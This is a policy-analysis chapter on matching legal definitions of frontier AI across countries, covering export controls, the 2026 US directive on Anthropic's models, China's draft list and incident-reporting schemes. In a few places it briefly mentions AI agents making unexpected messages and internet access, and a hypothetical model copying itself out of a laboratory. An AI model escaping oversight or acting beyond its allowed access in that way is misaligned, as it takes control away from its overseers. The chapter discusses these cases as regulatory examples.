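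The reasons for dual criminality are also weaker in an administrative case. A company that has to send documents abroad loses some secrecy and pays legal fees, but it doesn't lose its liberty. If it chose to sell in Europe, it could have checked European law beforehand. Governments therefore have less reason to demand matching laws before their regulators cooperate, though some still do. For example, the "substantially similar" condition on the help that the US Federal Trade Commission can give foreign agencies is close to a conduct test for regulators. Congress could relax this statutory condition for AI cases without weakening anyone's protection against extradition.

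## Export-control lists and the attempt to make them match

Governments that restrict exports faced the problem of mismatched laws long before AI. Germany achieves little by refusing to sell a machine to a suspicious buyer who can order the same machine from Japan. Groups of governments therefore agree on a control list, so that an item that needs a licence in one country needs one in the others too. Control lists are a closer comparison for frontier AI law than extradition is, because they apply to companies and define technical products. The United States and China have also begun to apply export controls to AI models themselves.

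### How a shared list works

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states founded in 1996, maintains the main shared list of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Members include the United States, Britain, Japan, India, Russia and almost all of the EU, but not China. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces the arrangement back to COCOM, the committee through which Western countries coordinated restrictions on sales to the Soviet bloc. Unlike COCOM's members, Wassenaar's members can't veto each other's exports.

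To add an item, a member proposes wording, and technical experts from the member states negotiate it over several meetings. The members then adopt the entry at their yearly meeting in Vienna if none objects. The Arrangement isn't a treaty, so the entry has no legal force until each government copies it into its own law. The European Commission does this for the whole EU in Annex I of the dual-use regulation, and the US Commerce Department does it in the Commerce Control List. A company that wants to export the item then applies to its own government, which decides alone.

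A shared list makes it easier to act against smugglers. Exporting a listed item without a licence is usually a crime, so an export that breaks one member's law would generally be a crime in the others, and dual criminality is rarely an obstacle.

Governments can read identical lists correctly and still make different decisions. Suppose Germany and Japan list the same laser, and a foreign university orders one from each. German officials refuse because they suspect the university works for its own country's army, while Japanese officials, who have no such intelligence, approve. For the most sensitive items, a member that approves a sale another member refused within the past three years has to tell the others, but the sale can still go ahead.

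### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the members added tools for "intrusion software" to the list. Britain had proposed the entry after reports that European companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents.

The text defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. To meet the definition, the software also had to either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path so that the program would run instructions from outside. The entry controlled the systems and software for generating, operating or delivering intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

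The drafters had spyware vendors in mind, but most exploits, including those that researchers write to prove a flaw is real, work by altering a program's path to run outside instructions. If a researcher in Munich found a flaw in an American browser and emailed the browser's maker a working exploit with notes on how to develop it, she might need a licence, because the notes were arguably controlled technology. If she posted everything on a public website instead, she would probably not need one, because the rules exempt information in the public domain. The entry thus favoured researchers who published an exploit for anyone to use, including criminals, over those who warned the manufacturer first.

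The EU's version took effect at the end of 2014. The US Commerce Department proposed its own in May 2015, with a policy of generally refusing licences for tools that contained previously unknown exploits. The department received more than 260 comments, many from security companies and researchers who feared the rule would hinder their ordinary work, and didn't adopt the proposal. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because it was difficult to get licences for exploits that contestants would reveal during the event.

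The United States went back to Wassenaar to ask for new wording. The main revision, in December 2017, changed "operation" of intrusion software and "communication" with it to the narrower term "command and control". It also excluded technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents, so the Munich researcher could now send her email. Commerce put the entry into force in March 2022, with an exception that allows many exports without an individual licence. For more than seven years, a spyware tool could need a licence under this entry in Germany but not in the United States, although both governments had agreed to the original text. Some of these tools still needed an American licence because they contained encryption.

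Countries that did adopt the entry enforced it unevenly. In 2015, Italy licensed the surveillance company Hacking Team to export to many countries, then revoked the licence in 2016, though the entry had not changed. In 2023, German prosecutors charged four former managers of the spyware maker FinFisher over an alleged unlicensed sale to Turkey.

The 2017 text is some evidence that governments should try to define hacking tools, since many of the objectors accepted it. But the drafters needed four years, and they succeeded largely by naming the defensive work they wanted to exclude. An entry for AI models that are good at finding software flaws would need similar exclusions, which would be harder to write because the same model can find a flaw for a hospital's security team or for an extortionist.

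### Matching lists without consensus

Consensus becomes harder to reach as a group grows. If each of 42 members had a 98% chance of accepting a proposal, and they decided independently, the chance that all of them would accept it is

0.98^42 ≈ 0.43

For a group of eight, it is about 85%. The actual chances vary widely between members. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments wanted new controls on technology that Russia's army could use, but Russia still had a say in whether Wassenaar adopted them. Few important entries got through, though the meetings are confidential, so outsiders can't check who blocked which proposal.

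Governments that agreed with each other began to write matching entries into their national lists instead. By mid-2024 Britain, France, Spain, the Netherlands and Canada had all restricted quantum computers with 34 or more qubits and a low error rate, in nearly the same words. None of them explained publicly why the threshold was 34. The United States added similar controls that September. It also created an exception that lets American exporters ship an item without a licence to countries with equivalent controls on it, and the US government decides which countries qualify for each item. In September 2025 the European Commission updated the EU's list with controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment that Wassenaar had failed to adopt.

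The United States had already used this kind of reward for chipmaking machines. American rules normally cover a foreign-made machine only if controlled American parts make up more than a certain share of its value. Rhodium Group's *All In* describes how Washington cut that share to zero for certain lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, but exempted countries with equivalent export controls. A Dutch machine with one American part would therefore fall under American rules unless the Netherlands controlled it too. A later package included incentives for countries such as Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

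These smaller groups move faster than Wassenaar, and they work well for lithography because so few countries make the machines. They would be less effective for AI models. Although American companies sell most of the strongest closed models, Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open ones, and China is unlikely to adopt a list that its rivals wrote partly to hold it back.

### Model weights on the American list

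The United States put AI models on its own list before any group had agreed on an entry for them. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued a rule usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that it created entry 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under an American arms embargo faced near-total restrictions, and the rest faced limits on how much computing power they could import.

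The entry did not cover open-weight models. This made legal sense, because export rules generally don't cover published information, but it meant that the control depended on the developer's business decision about whether to publish the weights. Sending Model X's weights to a data centre in Warsaw might need a licence if its developer kept them secret, but nobody would need one if the developer published them.

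The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text remained in the regulations for another year and a half. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs these controls, formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that entry 4E091 has been removed.

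The US export-control list therefore no longer has an entry for the weights of frontier models. But the government can demand a licence without one, as Anthropic had found out in June.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence for particular exports by sending it a private "is-informed" letter, which takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has regularly sent these letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China, often before publishing a broader rule.

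On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter that required a licence for any foreign person's access to Anthropic's two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

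The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

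Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using that ground to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. Commerce could reply that a narrower rule would be easy to evade, because a Russian agent can easily pose as a Canadian customer. That is a fair point about anonymous online users, but a poor reason to lock out Anthropic's foreign engineers, whose identities the company knew.

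The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), that exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not cover Fable 5, the model that ordinary customers used. On 30 June the department dropped the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, and customers began to regain access the next day.

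Foreign governments had no part in this. Anthropic said the organisations approved on 26 June were American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure, so a British hospital trust or a French power company had to wait. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

The letter also gave allied governments little to copy. It named two products and set no threshold of compute or capability, so officials in Tokyo could not have worked out which Japanese models, if any, belonged in the same category. It didn't cover other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, that Anthropic argued had abilities similar to those that had worried the government. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead put a temporary entry on its public list, with technical parameters for the models of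 concern. Other countries could then adopt the same parameters or explain why they preferred different ones.

The process in Washington was also brief. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review licence applications. Kessler added that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary review scheme President Trump set up earlier in June.

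### Is access to a model an export?

The law is fairly clear about weights. If Anthropic sent a copy of Fable's weights to a server in France, it would be exporting them. Letting a French engineer in San Francisco work with them could be a "deemed export", because American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Ordinary customers only send questions and receive answers, without getting access to the weights.

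Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this exchange is probably not a release of the model. The bureau wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release if it reveals nothing about the technology itself, and a Fable user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Mayer Brown points to three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau advised that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three are still on the bureau's website.

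Commerce's best answer is that access can slowly transfer the technology through distillation, in which a foreign laboratory trains its own model on millions of Fable's replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review replies that the deemed-export rule excludes the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the readable source code from it with enough work. By the same reasoning, it argues, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model an export.

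The analogy is good but imperfect, since distillation at scale may be easier and more valuable than reverse engineering. Even so, the argument would better justify limiting how many questions a customer can ask than banning questions altogether.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers another theory, that the model's answers are the export. American rules define technology as information for developing or using controlled items, so an answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. The intrusion-software entry would be an obvious candidate, because it covers technology for developing such software. But the theory fits only some answers. A Canadian who asked Fable to summarise a contract would receive no controlled technology, yet the letter applied to her too. Mayer Brown notes that the letter didn't identify any controlled item that the models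 helped to develop.

Rozenshtein also notes that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which would extend export controls to remote access. If Commerce already had this power, the bill would be largely unnecessary. A court wouldn't treat a bill passed by only one chamber as proof, but together with the bureau's own opinions, it makes the case against the letter stronger than the case for it, at least for ordinary customers.

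No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding the Export Control Reform Act. A week later the directive was no longer in force, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to decide. Legion could answer that courts may still hear a case if the defendant could easily do the same thing again, and Kessler's remark about tools would support that argument.

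In November the bureau took a more careful approach to remote use of *chips*. The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre, or to change how a data centre uses them, if the data centre will supply a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The requirement applies to shipping the physical chips or changing their use, and the bureau didn't classify renting a chip over the internet as an export.

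Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

At 40% of their peak speed, 750 such chips perform 3 × 10^17 operations a second. They would need almost 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The rule counts chips together when their data centres work as a single system, but a Chinese company might still rent from several unconnected ones. The limit should slow a company that wants to train a frontier model abroad, but it won't affect one that only wants to query an American model.

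### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control catalogue. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology, but excludes access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Companies had to start registering certain transfers the same day, before the rules were final.

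Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, explained the draft a week later. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), the account distinguished exporting a technology from offering a service. DeepSeek, for example, could keep answering questions from users in Paris, but might need approval to install a restricted model on a customer's server there. By then, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered the open release of models and the licensing of those models for use overseas.

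According to Yuyuan Tantian, the draft would require exporters to consider criteria such as training compute above 10^26 operations, more than two trillion parameters, or abilities among the ten best in the world. China's domestic rules on AI services have no compute threshold, so this would be the first sign of one in Chinese law, and it matches California's. Model X would exceed the compute threshold. Even with one trillion parameters in total, it would be well under the parameter threshold, so its status would depend on how the final text combines the criteria.

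Under a top-ten test, a model can become easier to export even though nothing about it has changed. A model that ranks eighth in October may rank twelfth by January because competitors have released better ones. This makes sense if the aim is to protect a technical lead, but less so if the aim is to stop dangerous technology from spreading, since the twelfth-best model may still be dangerous.

Some of the draft's restrictions don't depend on a model's size. China would ban the export of models trained on the state's "core data", a legal category for its most sensitive information, and restrict the export of those trained on the less sensitive "important data". It would also ban the export of AI agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would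 prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities. Security researchers could object to the restriction on vulnerability discovery much as they objected to Wassenaar's 2013 entry, since defenders need to discover vulnerabilities too.

The draft would exempt technology that is already public and give new open-source releases a quick automatic licence. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than the draft's figure, but its weights would no longer need a licence because they are already public.

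The two governments thus reached opposite conclusions in the same year about whether remote access is an export.

| What the developer does | Usual American practice | Letter of 12 June | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets a customer in France use the model online | Not an export | Licence required | Not an export |
| Installs the weights on a server in France | Export, with a licence if the item or the recipient is controlled | Licence required | Export, with a licence if the model is restricted |
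| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Generally outside the rules | Licence required | Quick automatic licence |

Commercial interests may explain part of the difference. Chinese developers are trying to win foreign customers with low prices, and requiring a licence for every user would ruin that business. In June Washington was trying to stop foreigners from using an AI capability, so where the model's weights were stored hardly mattered.

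The difference affects foreign regulators. While the June letter was in force, Anthropic needed American permission to let a European inspector test Mythos. Under China's draft, a Chinese developer could give the same inspector API access without a licence, though it would probably need approval to hand over the weights.

It also affects criminal cases. Wilful breaches of American export law carry up to 20 years in prison, so dual criminality applies to them in a way that it doesn't to most frontier AI duties. Suppose the June letter were still in force and a reseller in Toronto had secretly sold access to Fable 5 to customers in Europe. If the United States requested her extradition, a Canadian court would consider her conduct, which was selling subscriptions to an online service. Canada requires no export licence for that, so the request would probably fail unless she had also defrauded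 someone. It would probably succeed if she had instead smuggled a chipmaking machine that is on both countries' control lists.

### The European list

The EU's dual-use list has entries for advanced chips and quantum computers, but the 2025 update added none for AI models or their weights. A French developer can therefore normally send its model's weights to Brazil without a licence, even if the AI Act places the model in the systemic-risk tier. The two laws serve different purposes, and neither refers to the other's categories.

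The intrusion-software entry, which the EU shares with the United States, might cover a few models. It applies to software "specially designed or modified" to generate intrusion software. A general-purpose model that happens to write good exploits was not specially designed for that. A company that fine-tuned one on thousands of exploits and sold it to police forces as a hacking tool would have a much weaker argument that the entry doesn't apply. Officials in Berlin and Washington could read the same words and still disagree about how much fine-tuning counts as a modification for that purpose.

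If the EU did list a model, posting its weights for download would easily count as an export, because the EU's definition includes making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. Offering access through a chatbot fits that definition poorly because the customer never obtains the software, though a government that wanted to follow Washington's reading could try to interpret "making available" to cover it.

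European authorities can also require a licence for an unlisted item by informing the exporter that the item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or to military uses in a country under an arms embargo. This power resembles an American is-informed letter. But it depends on a suspected use, and the EU has no general deemed-export rule, so it would be a weak basis for denying a Canadian engineer access to a model in Paris.

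### "Super Intelligence"

American officials have meanwhile changed the name of the technology. According to a footnote in the November chip rule, "Super Intelligence" and "SI" replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" under Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The rule refers to "advanced SI semiconductors" and "advanced SI models". Elsewhere, superintelligence usually means a future system far better than people at almost everything.

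The change almost certainly has no legal effect in this rule. The footnote replaces one term with another, but the controls apply to chips based on their classification numbers and processing performance, which the new term does not affect. An executive order also can't amend an act of Congress, a state law or a foreign law, so California's definition of a frontier model and the EU's definition of an AI system do not change. A foreign court that applied the conduct test would also ignore the label.

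The new name could still cause practical mistakes. A translator in Seoul might take a licence condition about "SI models" to cover only systems beyond human ability, of which there might be none, and advise a client that it can ignore the condition. The change would become a legal problem if a later American rule gave "Super Intelligence" its own definition, such as a minimum level of capability, while other governments kept treating it as a synonym for AI.

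## Ways to make different definitions work together

Governments with different legal definitions of dangerous AI can rewrite them to match, or agree to help each other enforce their laws without checking whether the definitions match. Both approaches have long been used outside AI.

One case is enough to compare the methods. Suppose a Californian developer releases Model X after 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training, before its reinforcement learning. A criminal uses it to shut down a hospital in Lyon, and two patients die. The model is in the EU's systemic-risk tier, so the developer must report the deaths to the AI Office. California doesn't class it as a frontier model, so under the state's frontier law, officials there receive no records about it and can't demand any.

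### A single definition

Governments already share a definition of AI itself. The OECD's definition of an "AI system", revised in November 2023, describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The EU AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention and California's SB 53 all use close variants. Governments could accept this wording easily because almost any AI product fits it, and each law separately specifies which products it regulates. Agreeing on a compute threshold is harder because the threshold determines which companies bear the costs of regulation.

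American states have converged on a common definition without a treaty. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect" in which the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved towards California's SB 53 once it had passed in its milder final form. CSIS also traces similarities between American and European rules to people who worked on both. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported California's failed SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of another of the Code's working groups and co-wrote California's expert report on frontier AI.

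If California and the EU adopted the same compute threshold, the effect on the Lyon case would depend on the number they chose. If both used 10^25 operations, both would have a safety framework and an incident report from the developer. If both used 10^26, their definitions would match, but neither would cover the model. They would also have to agree on how to count compute, or they could still disagree about whether the later version of Model X is covered.

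A shared threshold may also become outdated, and a treaty that needs everyone's consent is slow to change. Under the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, if the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The change also binds the countries that voted against it. Governments would probably be reluctant to accept such votes on AI, which many of them consider strategically important.

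Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies an agreed ceiling on training compute, a harsher measure that raises much the same question of when to change the number. Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the ceiling. A date is easy to verify but has little to do with how dangerous AI is at the time. An expert panel could judge the danger better, but governments might not trust its judgment.

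### A list of offences that need no match

The European Arrest Warrant, in use since 2004, removes the dual-criminality check for 32 categories of crime, including terrorism, corruption, fraud and "computer-related crime". The judge issuing the warrant ticks the relevant category on a form. If the offence carries a maximum prison sentence of at least three years in that judge's country, the court receiving the warrant may not ask whether the conduct is also a crime in its own country, though it may still ask this for other offences.

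A court can still refuse surrender if any part of the offence took place in its own country, and it must halt a surrender that would expose the person to a real risk of inhuman treatment. Member states must agree unanimously to add a category.

A Belgian lawyers' association argued that the categories were too vague to satisfy the principle of legality. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in 2007 because the issuing country's law, not the list, defines the offence, and that law has to be clear.

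Disputes continued over which offences fit a category. Spain sought the rapper Valtònyc from Belgium over his lyrics and ticked "terrorism". Glorifying terrorism carried a maximum sentence of two years when he released the songs, but Spain had raised it to three before seeking his surrender. The Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that the older maximum counted, so Belgian judges could check dual criminality after all, and they refused to surrender him. When the EU adopted a similar list for evidence in 2008, Germany reserved the right to keep checking six categories that it considered too vague, including computer-related crime.

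If the Lyon attacker lived in Warsaw, France could already use the list to have him surrendered. It could not use the list against the developer, because none of the main frontier AI regimes makes it a crime to breach its duties. Adding a category of "frontier AI offences" would help only after countries had created such offences. A country that considered the open release of model weights legitimate would probably want an exception, much as Belgium excluded abortion and euthanasia from the category that covers murder.

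An EU scheme from 2005 is closer to what AI regulators need, because it applies to fines, including fines on companies. It covers 39 categories of offence, one of which is breaches of national laws that implement EU rules. A member state must collect another member state's fine from a company even if its own law doesn't recognise corporate criminal liability. EU countries accept this because they share a supreme court and a body of basic rights. American courts have refused to collect foreign penalties for two centuries, and would need an act of Congress or a treaty before they collected EU fines.

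### Help whether or not the conduct is illegal at home

Securities regulators have agreed to share evidence even when their laws define violations differently. Under a memorandum that the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) adopted in 2002, a regulator may not refuse to help on the grounds that "the type of conduct under investigation would not be a violation" of its own laws. About 130 regulators have signed. Signatories made 56 requests in 2003 and more than 3,000 a year by the mid-2010s. These figures include unsuccessful requests, but regulators probably would not have kept asking if they seldom got help.

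A regulator that receives a request must hand over relevant documents from its files and use its powers to obtain bank and brokerage records and take witness statements. The requesting regulator must explain the case, keep the material confidential and use it only for permitted purposes, chiefly enforcing securities law. The regulator receiving the request can refuse if complying would break domestic law, if it has already begun a criminal case against the same people on the same facts, or if helping would harm the public interest.

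Before IOSCO admits a regulator, a screening group checks that the applicant's legislation gives it the required powers, and many countries changed their laws to qualify. In the United States, Congress had already authorised the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1988 to gather evidence for foreign regulators, even if the conduct would not break American law. The Federal Trade Commission's power is narrower because of its "substantially similar" condition.

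An AI version of the memorandum would help most in the Lyon case if the European Commission distrusted the developer's answers. The Commission could ask an American authority to obtain the original test records, and the authority could not refuse on the grounds that Model X was below 10^26 operations. But an American authority would first need the power to compel documents for a foreign case about AI safety. The AI Security Institute in London would face the same problem because it tests models by agreement. It could send requests under the memorandum but could not force a company to comply with one.

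The exceptions can also prevent the promised cooperation. China's securities regulator signed the memorandum in 2007, yet American regulators spent about a decade trying to see auditors' working papers for Chinese companies listed in New York. China restricted access partly because the papers might contain state secrets. American inspectors obtained full access only in 2022, after Congress threatened to remove the companies from American exchanges. Test results for a model that can attack power grids would raise stronger secrecy objections than auditors' papers.

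### Accepting another government's rules

A government can also treat compliance with another government's law as compliance with its own. SB 53 allows this for incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare to the office that it intends to meet the state's reporting requirements by following the federal rules, in which case breaking those rules also violates California's law.

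California could recognise federal rules that don't require any reports to the state, and so get less information than it would under its own scheme. For now there is no federal frontier AI law to recognise.

The power doesn't extend to foreign rules. If California's legislature extended it to the EU's, California could accept European reports for most incidents. It could keep its own rules for imminent danger, because the Code of Practice has no equivalent of California's 24-hour warning, and for incidents during tests before release, which EU law may exempt.

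Recognition would save the developer of the finished Model X from writing two reports on one incident. It would not affect reporting of the attack in Lyon, because California has no reporting requirement for the earlier version that a European report could satisfy.

A court can also undo recognition. The European Commission twice decided that American arrangements protected Europeans' personal data adequately, and the Court of Justice struck down both decisions, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. A third arrangement survived its first court challenge in 2025. A company that had built its reporting around a recognised foreign scheme would face the same risk of a court striking down that recognition.

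### A common incident record

Governments could instead agree on what an incident report contains and let each country classify the incident afterwards under its own law. In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The criteria include the harm, the people affected, the economic sector and the AI model. The OECD also distinguishes incidents from "hazards", which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident, so near misses can go into the same system.

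In the Lyon case, the developer would file one record giving the date, the version of Model X, how the attacker used it, the deaths and the steps taken since. The AI Office would mark it as a serious incident. California would mark it as outside SB 53, but its officials would still know about an attack that could also happen in Fresno. The record could also include training compute, so that each government could apply its own threshold without asking the developer again.

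The OECD's format is voluntary, as is the reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima process, which the OECD also launched in February 2025. About 20 organisations took part in the framework's first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. They answered questions about how they assess risks, secure their systems and manage incidents. Regulators can use the answers to compare companies' procedures, but the answers aren't a record of the incidents that occurred.

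Other fields require common records, or at least use them routinely. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives the example of nuclear safety, where the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard vocabulary lets countries interpret an accident without renegotiating terms in a crisis. A shared vocabulary doesn't always produce agreement. In March 2011 the French nuclear regulator rated the Fukushima accident at level 6 on the seven-level international scale, while Japan still rated it at level 4. Japan raised its rating to 5 within days and to 7 in April. Because everyone knew what the levels meant, the disagreement was about the facts of the accident.

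Mengesha's other example, the International Health Regulations, may suit AI better because they don't rely on a closed list of diseases. A government answers four questions about an outbreak: whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it might spread internationally and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of its assessment.

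With suitable changes, this test would have covered the agents' messages and internet access that an OpenAI team noticed in late May 2026. The activity was unexpected and could plausibly have spread to other countries. Those two yes answers would have required a notification well before the attack on Hugging Face. However, the test would also produce more false alarms.

Mengesha doubts that AI incidents will fit standard categories as neatly as nuclear ones. For example, a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but then fails to improve itself might be a near miss or the start of something worse. Mengesha therefore proposes a registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would file plans for how they would respond to given scenarios. If the French health ministry and an American cloud company had both filed plans for an attack like the one in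 Lyon, each would know whom the other intended to call, even if they didn't agree on what to call the attack.

### Naming models together, or moving the threshold

Regulators could also publish a joint list of models instead of a formula. Each year the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, names about 30 banks whose failure could damage the world economy, and national authorities make those banks hold extra capital. A bank's score depends largely on its share of worldwide totals for measures such as size and cross-border business, so the standard rises as the industry grows. Supervisors can also add a bank on their own judgment.

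A joint panel could name the early version of Model X even though it is below California's threshold. Each government would then apply its own duties to the model, though California would first have to amend SB 53. Washington could propose a name without revealing its classified test, but a court might reject a decision based on secret evidence. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled an asset freeze on Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a United Nations sanctions list, because the EU had never told him the evidence against him. The panel would also have to work much faster than bank regulators, since companies release new models every few weeks. It couldn't name an unreleased model it didn't know existed.

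Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, would prefer that Congress direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write and regularly update a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks the laws address. Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for the present compute thresholds and cites a projection by Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, though the threshold was meant for a handful. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models stayed under 10^26 is a reason to treat the projection with caution, but it also supports Maldonado's other objection, that efficient training lets powerful models fall below the threshold.

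How a definition moves makes a large difference. The simplest rule would set the threshold T at a tenth of the largest known training run M:

T = M ÷ 10

If the largest run took 4 × 10^26 operations, T would be 4 × 10^25 and the rule would cover even the early version of Model X. If the largest run later reached 4 × 10^27, T would rise to 4 × 10^26 and the rule would no longer cover either version, even though Model X could still shut down a hospital.

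Maldonado's definition would measure dangerous capabilities, but Maldonado also wants the category to stay relatively small. These aims will conflict if dangerous capabilities become common. If fifty companies had models that could hack hospitals, a definition based on danger would have to cover all fifty, while one limited to the most advanced models might cover only five. The broader category seems better for incident reports, because an extra report takes little work, and the narrower one makes more sense for expensive duties such as outside audits.

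### What governments have proposed

Finland and Norway began the current round of diplomacy. On 21 September 2026, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments for shared reporting of serious safety incidents. It also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". It doesn't define those thresholds or specify who would measure them. Its signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore and Kenya and the president of the European Commission. Four days later, the number of countries had reached 26, without the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

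The second text, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), addresses the matching problem more directly. Nine heads of state and government and nine companies signed it on 9 November. The signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening reporting arrangements to align on how to classify incidents. They would share information on serious cyber incidents, losses of control and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". This last phrase could cover what OpenAI's team saw in May. Both OpenAI and Hugging Face signed the declaration.

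But the declaration contains no classification to align on, and the signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak, which is fair with respect to its legal force. The agreement to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format is firmer, and would make it easier for one country to use another's tests.

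Britain wants to go further during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four "guardrails" for a proposed Manchester Compact. People must be able to tell when AI goes wrong and step in; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check developers' work; and the public must be confident that AI is used for good and kept out of the wrong hands. The announcement doesn't specify which models the compact would cover, which incidents count or how quickly they must be reported. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, which may settle some of these questions.

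Britain plans to seek international agreement on AI regulation before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This delay has a drawback, because Britain can offer its partners expertise but cannot compel developers to provide evidence until Parliament gives a British authority the power to demand their records. A separate cybersecurity bill may help sooner by requiring essential services, including health care, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. This requirement would apply whichever model the attacker used, so it would not depend on a definition of a frontier model, though a hospital might not know that AI was involved.

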